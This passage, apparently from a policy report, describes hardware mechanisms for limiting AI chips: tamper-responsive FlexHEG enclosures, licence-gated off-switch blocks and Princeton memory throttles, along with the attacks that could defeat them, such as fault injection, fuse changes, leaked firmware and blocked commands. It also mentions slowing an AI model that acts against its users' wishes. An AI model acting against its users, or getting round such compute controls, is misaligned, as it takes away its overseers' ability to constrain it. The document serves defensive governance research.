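
- Charged capacitors send a damaging voltage through the chip. A maker could add these to existing designs.
- The system blows thousands or millions of antifuses, elements that start out disconnected and become permanently connected. The chip works only if they are in a particular pattern, so this requires a new chip design.
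- A small electrical pulse ignites nanothermite, a reactive material on the chip's surface, and the heat destroys the circuits. This is the most experimental option.

The antifuse version follows the rule that the mining card violated, because an owner who learned to blow the antifuses could only ruin the chip.

Petrie and colleagues would keep the tamper response entirely separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger it remotely. Otherwise, an attacker who took over the processor's software could destroy thousands of chips at once. Even with the separation, the attacker could stop the chips through the processor, but that would be reversible.

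A design without a battery could derive the chip's secret key from the electrical properties of the enclosure wall, so that breaking the wall destroys the key. Deriving the key may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks. After the key was destroyed, the AI chip would also keep working unless it needed the key to decrypt something, such as its firmware. If one employee of the chipmaker leaked a decrypted copy of that firmware, owners could use it on every chip.

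Heat makes the enclosure harder to build. Some AI chips give off as much as 1,200 watts, so air or coolant must pass through the wall without giving an attacker a way in. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing air through metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path into the enclosure. Sealing a whole rack would be easier, but then a single fault could require opening it. If each of 72 chips has a 1 percent chance of failing in a year, the chance that at least one fails is about 51 percent. The maker would have to include spare chips and leave the broken ones in place.

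The best evidence for the enclosure comes from small security processors that banks and others use to protect cryptographic keys. At the time of the report, IBM and a company called Private Machines sold four devices with the highest rating under the US standard for such equipment. Nobody had publicly broken them, although researchers had broken an older IBM model. But Petrie and Aarne think governments could probably defeat even the best current enclosures, at an unknown cost per device. How well FlexHEG protects a performance cap would depend largely on that cost.

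The enclosure would not detect an attack through software. The guarantee processor runs firmware that its maker can update, and a flaw like the one behind the GeForce unlocks could let an owner take control of the processor without tampering with the enclosure. Petrie and colleagues want the design to be open source so that outsiders can look for flaws. Petrie and Aarne also suggest using three processors from different manufacturers and acting on the majority's output. This would help if one processor's design were faulty or deliberately compromised, but not if all three ran the same faulty code.

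FlexHEG exists as a detailed design and a prototype that monitors a chip's power use. Ansari classes it as needing further research and notes that nobody has published how much passing all the chip's data through another processor would reduce performance. Petrie and Aarne aim to add only 1 to 2 percent to a chip's cost in typical use, or about $270 to $540 for a $27,000 H200. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early ones to compromise on security.

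### Thousands of small off-switches

In Petrie's embedded off-switch, the maker spreads thousands of "security blocks" over the die, so that permission to run doesn't depend on a single processor. Each contains a random-number generator, a signature checker, a counter and a small circuit that the chip needs for its normal work, such as a switch that directs data.

When the chip starts, all the counters are at zero, so the circuits they control do not work. Each block generates a 128-bit random number as a challenge. The chip collects the challenges, and its owner sends them to the licensing authority. If the authority agrees, it signs a licence for each challenge. Each block checks its licence with a public key hardwired into the die, then adds the permitted amount of use to its counter. Every operation reduces the counter by one, and at zero the circuit stops again.

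Every challenge is new, so owners cannot reuse licences and the chip needs no permanent record of them. The main type of block also stores no secret that an attacker could extract.

Petrie estimates that a chip has to send out roughly 10 kB of data. With 128-bit challenges, 1,000 blocks produce 16 kB and 10,000 produce 160 kB, so the estimate fits a chip with several hundred blocks. Petrie acknowledges that even this small amount may worry operators of data centres with no outside connection. Random numbers look just like encrypted data, so an operator could not tell from the output alone whether it contained something secret, such as an encryption key, which typically takes up only 32 bytes.

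Petrie wants to stop anyone from unlocking 10,000 or more chips. The main adversary is a secret, non-state project with a $1 billion budget and hardware expertise. A more ambitious aim is to resist a government that attacks the chips openly and may have helped make them.

Defeating one block frees only one small circuit. Suppose an attacker has a 99.9 percent chance of bypassing each block without damaging the circuit next to it. The chance of bypassing 1,000 blocks in a row is then 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37 percent. For 10,000 blocks it is about one in 22,000. The same difficulty would apply to fault injection, especially if the blocks ran their checks at random times.

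This calculation assumes that the attacker needs every block. GPUs can work with some of their SMs switched off, so an attacker who failed in a few SMs might do without them. To prevent this, the maker would also have to put blocks in parts that the whole chip shares, such as the connections between SMs and memory.

A flaw that all the blocks share would be more serious, because an attacker could use it against every block on every chip. Petrie therefore recommends mixing several designs:

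- Some blocks use a different signature method, ideally one that quantum computers could not break.
- Some build the challenge from a stored licence count instead of a random number. Daily licences for five years would use about 2,000 antifuses per block. An attacker might stop the count by cutting off the high voltage that writes them.
- Some use no cryptography. The maker stores 10,000 secret bits in the block and gives the authority a copy. Each licence must contain 50 bits that the block selects at random. After 100 licences, an eavesdropper would know at most half of the secret, and would have to guess about 25 of the next 50 bits. At one guess per second, trying all 2²⁵ combinations would take about a year.

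The main type of block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up 0.5 percent of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Petrie bases this estimate on published designs for the parts and reports no prototype. Ansari thinks the transistor budget is tight once designers add protection against voltage glitches and attackers who measure a block's power use. Mistakes would also be hard to fix, because a maker cannot update circuits in chips it has sold.

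Petrie's design stops the whole chip, but a maker could adapt it to enforce a performance cap. The maker could put the blocks only in the SMs that would take the chip over a legal limit, and the authority would issue no licences for them. This would protect the hidden capacity much better than a single firmware setting does.

### Throttles on cache and shared memory

In July 2026, Ma and Forzani of Princeton University proposed slowing AI work through the chip's memory system in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*. They want to be able to slow an AI model that may be acting against its users' wishes without shutting down everything else on the chip.

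They limit two kinds of fast memory on the die. The L2 cache holds recently used data for all the SMs, so they don't have to fetch it again from the main memory beside the die. Shared memory is a smaller store inside each SM. The researchers tested their throttles in Accel-Sim, a cycle-by-cycle GPU simulator, set to imitate an Nvidia A100. The table shows how much two typical matrix multiplications slowed when each resource was cut to one eighth, or when the L2 cache's delay rose eightfold.

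| Throttle | Loss when processing a prompt | Loss when generating text | Added flip-flops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller L2 cache | 80% | 3% | 5,120 |
| Longer delay before the L2 cache handles a request | 3% | 80% | 10,680 |
| Fewer responses per second from the L2 cache | 66% | 19% | 10,400 |
| Fewer simultaneous accesses to shared memory | 63% | 17% | none |

Ma and Forzani say each throttle needs fewer than about 10,000 flip-flops (circuits that store one bit each), though two of their designs slightly exceed that number. Even those designs are tiny on a chip with tens of billions of transistors.

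The two kinds of work respond differently because prompt processing reuses data far more than text generation does. When a model processes a prompt, many SMs use the same data. A smaller cache discards that data while the SMs still need it, so they must fetch it again from main memory. A longer delay does little harm, because an SM has plenty of other calculations to do while it waits.

Text generation reuses little data, so a smaller cache barely affects it. But the SMs soon run out of other work, so any extra delay leaves them idle.

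The delay throttle's effect on text generation depends on how many users the chip serves at once. The simulated chip generated text for 128 users. In further simulations, the work began to behave like prompt processing when the matrix had somewhere between 512 and 1,024 rows. In text generation, each row represents one user. An operator could therefore weaken the throttle by serving more users together, so a regulator would need to combine it with one of the other limits.

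The throttles take effect quickly. After the deepest cut to shared memory, performance settled within about 5,000 cycles. With the smaller cache it took about 80,000, because old data stayed in the closed-off sections until new data replaced it elsewhere. At the A100's 1.41 billion cycles per second, that is about 57 microseconds. (The paper gives about 50 milliseconds, apparently by mistake.)

Six programs for other purposes, including scientific computing and graphics, mostly slowed down far less than the language-model calculations. Nvidia's mining limiter also slowed one kind of work, but it had to detect that work first. The Princeton throttles have no detector that someone could fool, because they restrict a resource that language models depend on.

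Ma and Forzani argue that rewriting the AI software would recover little speed, because the routines they simulated were already highly optimised. They did not test this by writing new routines for a throttled chip. The claim needs testing, because programmers found ways around the slow instruction on the CMP 170HX and the slow links on the H800. Ma and Forzani also did not simulate training, but its large matrix multiplications resemble those in prompt processing and would probably respond similarly.

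Ma and Forzani allow for an adversary with physical access to the chip, but assume that nobody can alter its hardware. The fuse attack on the mining card's GA100 die shows why that assumption is too strong. Kate changed the permanent settings that controlled which parts the existing circuits enabled, without rebuilding any circuits. Similarly, an attacker could leave the Princeton throttles intact and change the setting that controls how strongly they act. Ma and Forzani say that software cannot reach this setting, but do not explain how the chip would protect it from fault injection.

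An attacker might also interfere with the command that activates a throttle. Ma and Forzani suggest that a trusted authority could send a signed command, which the chip would verify. The signature prevents forgery, but an owner could block the command by keeping the chip offline. Petrie's blocks avoid this problem because they stop working unless a licence arrives. A chipmaker could protect the throttles in the same way, by starting them at their strongest level and relaxing them only with a valid licence.

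### What a regulator could check

| Design | What a regulator could check | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed Set | The speed of data transfers between chips from different sets | Whether the owner can obtain the keys, or train with little communication |
| FlexHEG | The published design, samples of the hardware, and whether breaking open an enclosure disables the chip | Whether a better-equipped attacker could get in unnoticed |
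| Embedded off-switches | Whether the chip stops without a licence, and whether every data path runs through several blocks | Flaws that all the blocks share, and theft of the authority's signing key |
| Princeton throttles | Speed on several AI tasks at each level | Whether an owner could change the level or block the command |

For all four designs, regulators would have to examine the hardware as well as test its speed. Petrie and colleagues suggest taking sample components apart to check that they match the maker's design documents. To check the off-switches, a laboratory with the maker's layout files could image a few chips and trace the data paths. However, a bypass in one block could be easy to miss because it could involve only a few transistors.

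The Princeton throttles would also expose a gap in US export rules. They do not change the chip's theoretical number of multiplications, so a chip that had lost 80 percent of its speed in processing prompts would keep the same total processing performance (TPP). The January 2026 rule also requires figures for main memory and interconnect bandwidth, but not for cache. To give a chipmaker credit for such a limit, BIS would have to measure performance on real AI tasks.

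### How long it would take to replace today's chips

Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding new circuits to all leading AI chips would take one to four years. They use data from the research institute Epoch AI to estimate that older chips would remain useful for developing the most advanced AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from when chipmakers start work. If they started in January 2027, the new chips would replace older ones in developing the most advanced AI between late 2030 and late 2034.

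The old chips would remain, but their share of total computing power would shrink. Petrie cites an estimate that the computing power of all Nvidia chips doubles every ten months. At that rate, the chips in use when the new generation arrived would provide about 11 percent of the total after 2.7 years and 4 percent after 3.9. If growth slowed, their share would shrink more slowly. Even a small share could be enough for an owner whose plans do not require the most advanced AI.

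Ansari cites a similar estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for widespread use. This leaves little time, because governments can require such hardware only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips. China is investing heavily in its own production, and Ansari expects that governments could lose this opportunity before the most demanding designs are ready.

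Retrofitting existing chips could be faster. Petrie and Aarne suggest replacing the network card, which connects a server to the rest of the data centre, with one that acts as the guarantee processor. The new card would have access to the traffic passing through it and could also read the AI chip's memory directly, although a sophisticated owner might be able to falsify what it reads. They also suggest securing existing chips with tamper-evident seals and monitoring them with cameras, as inspectors do with nuclear material. Both measures would need the owner's cooperation.
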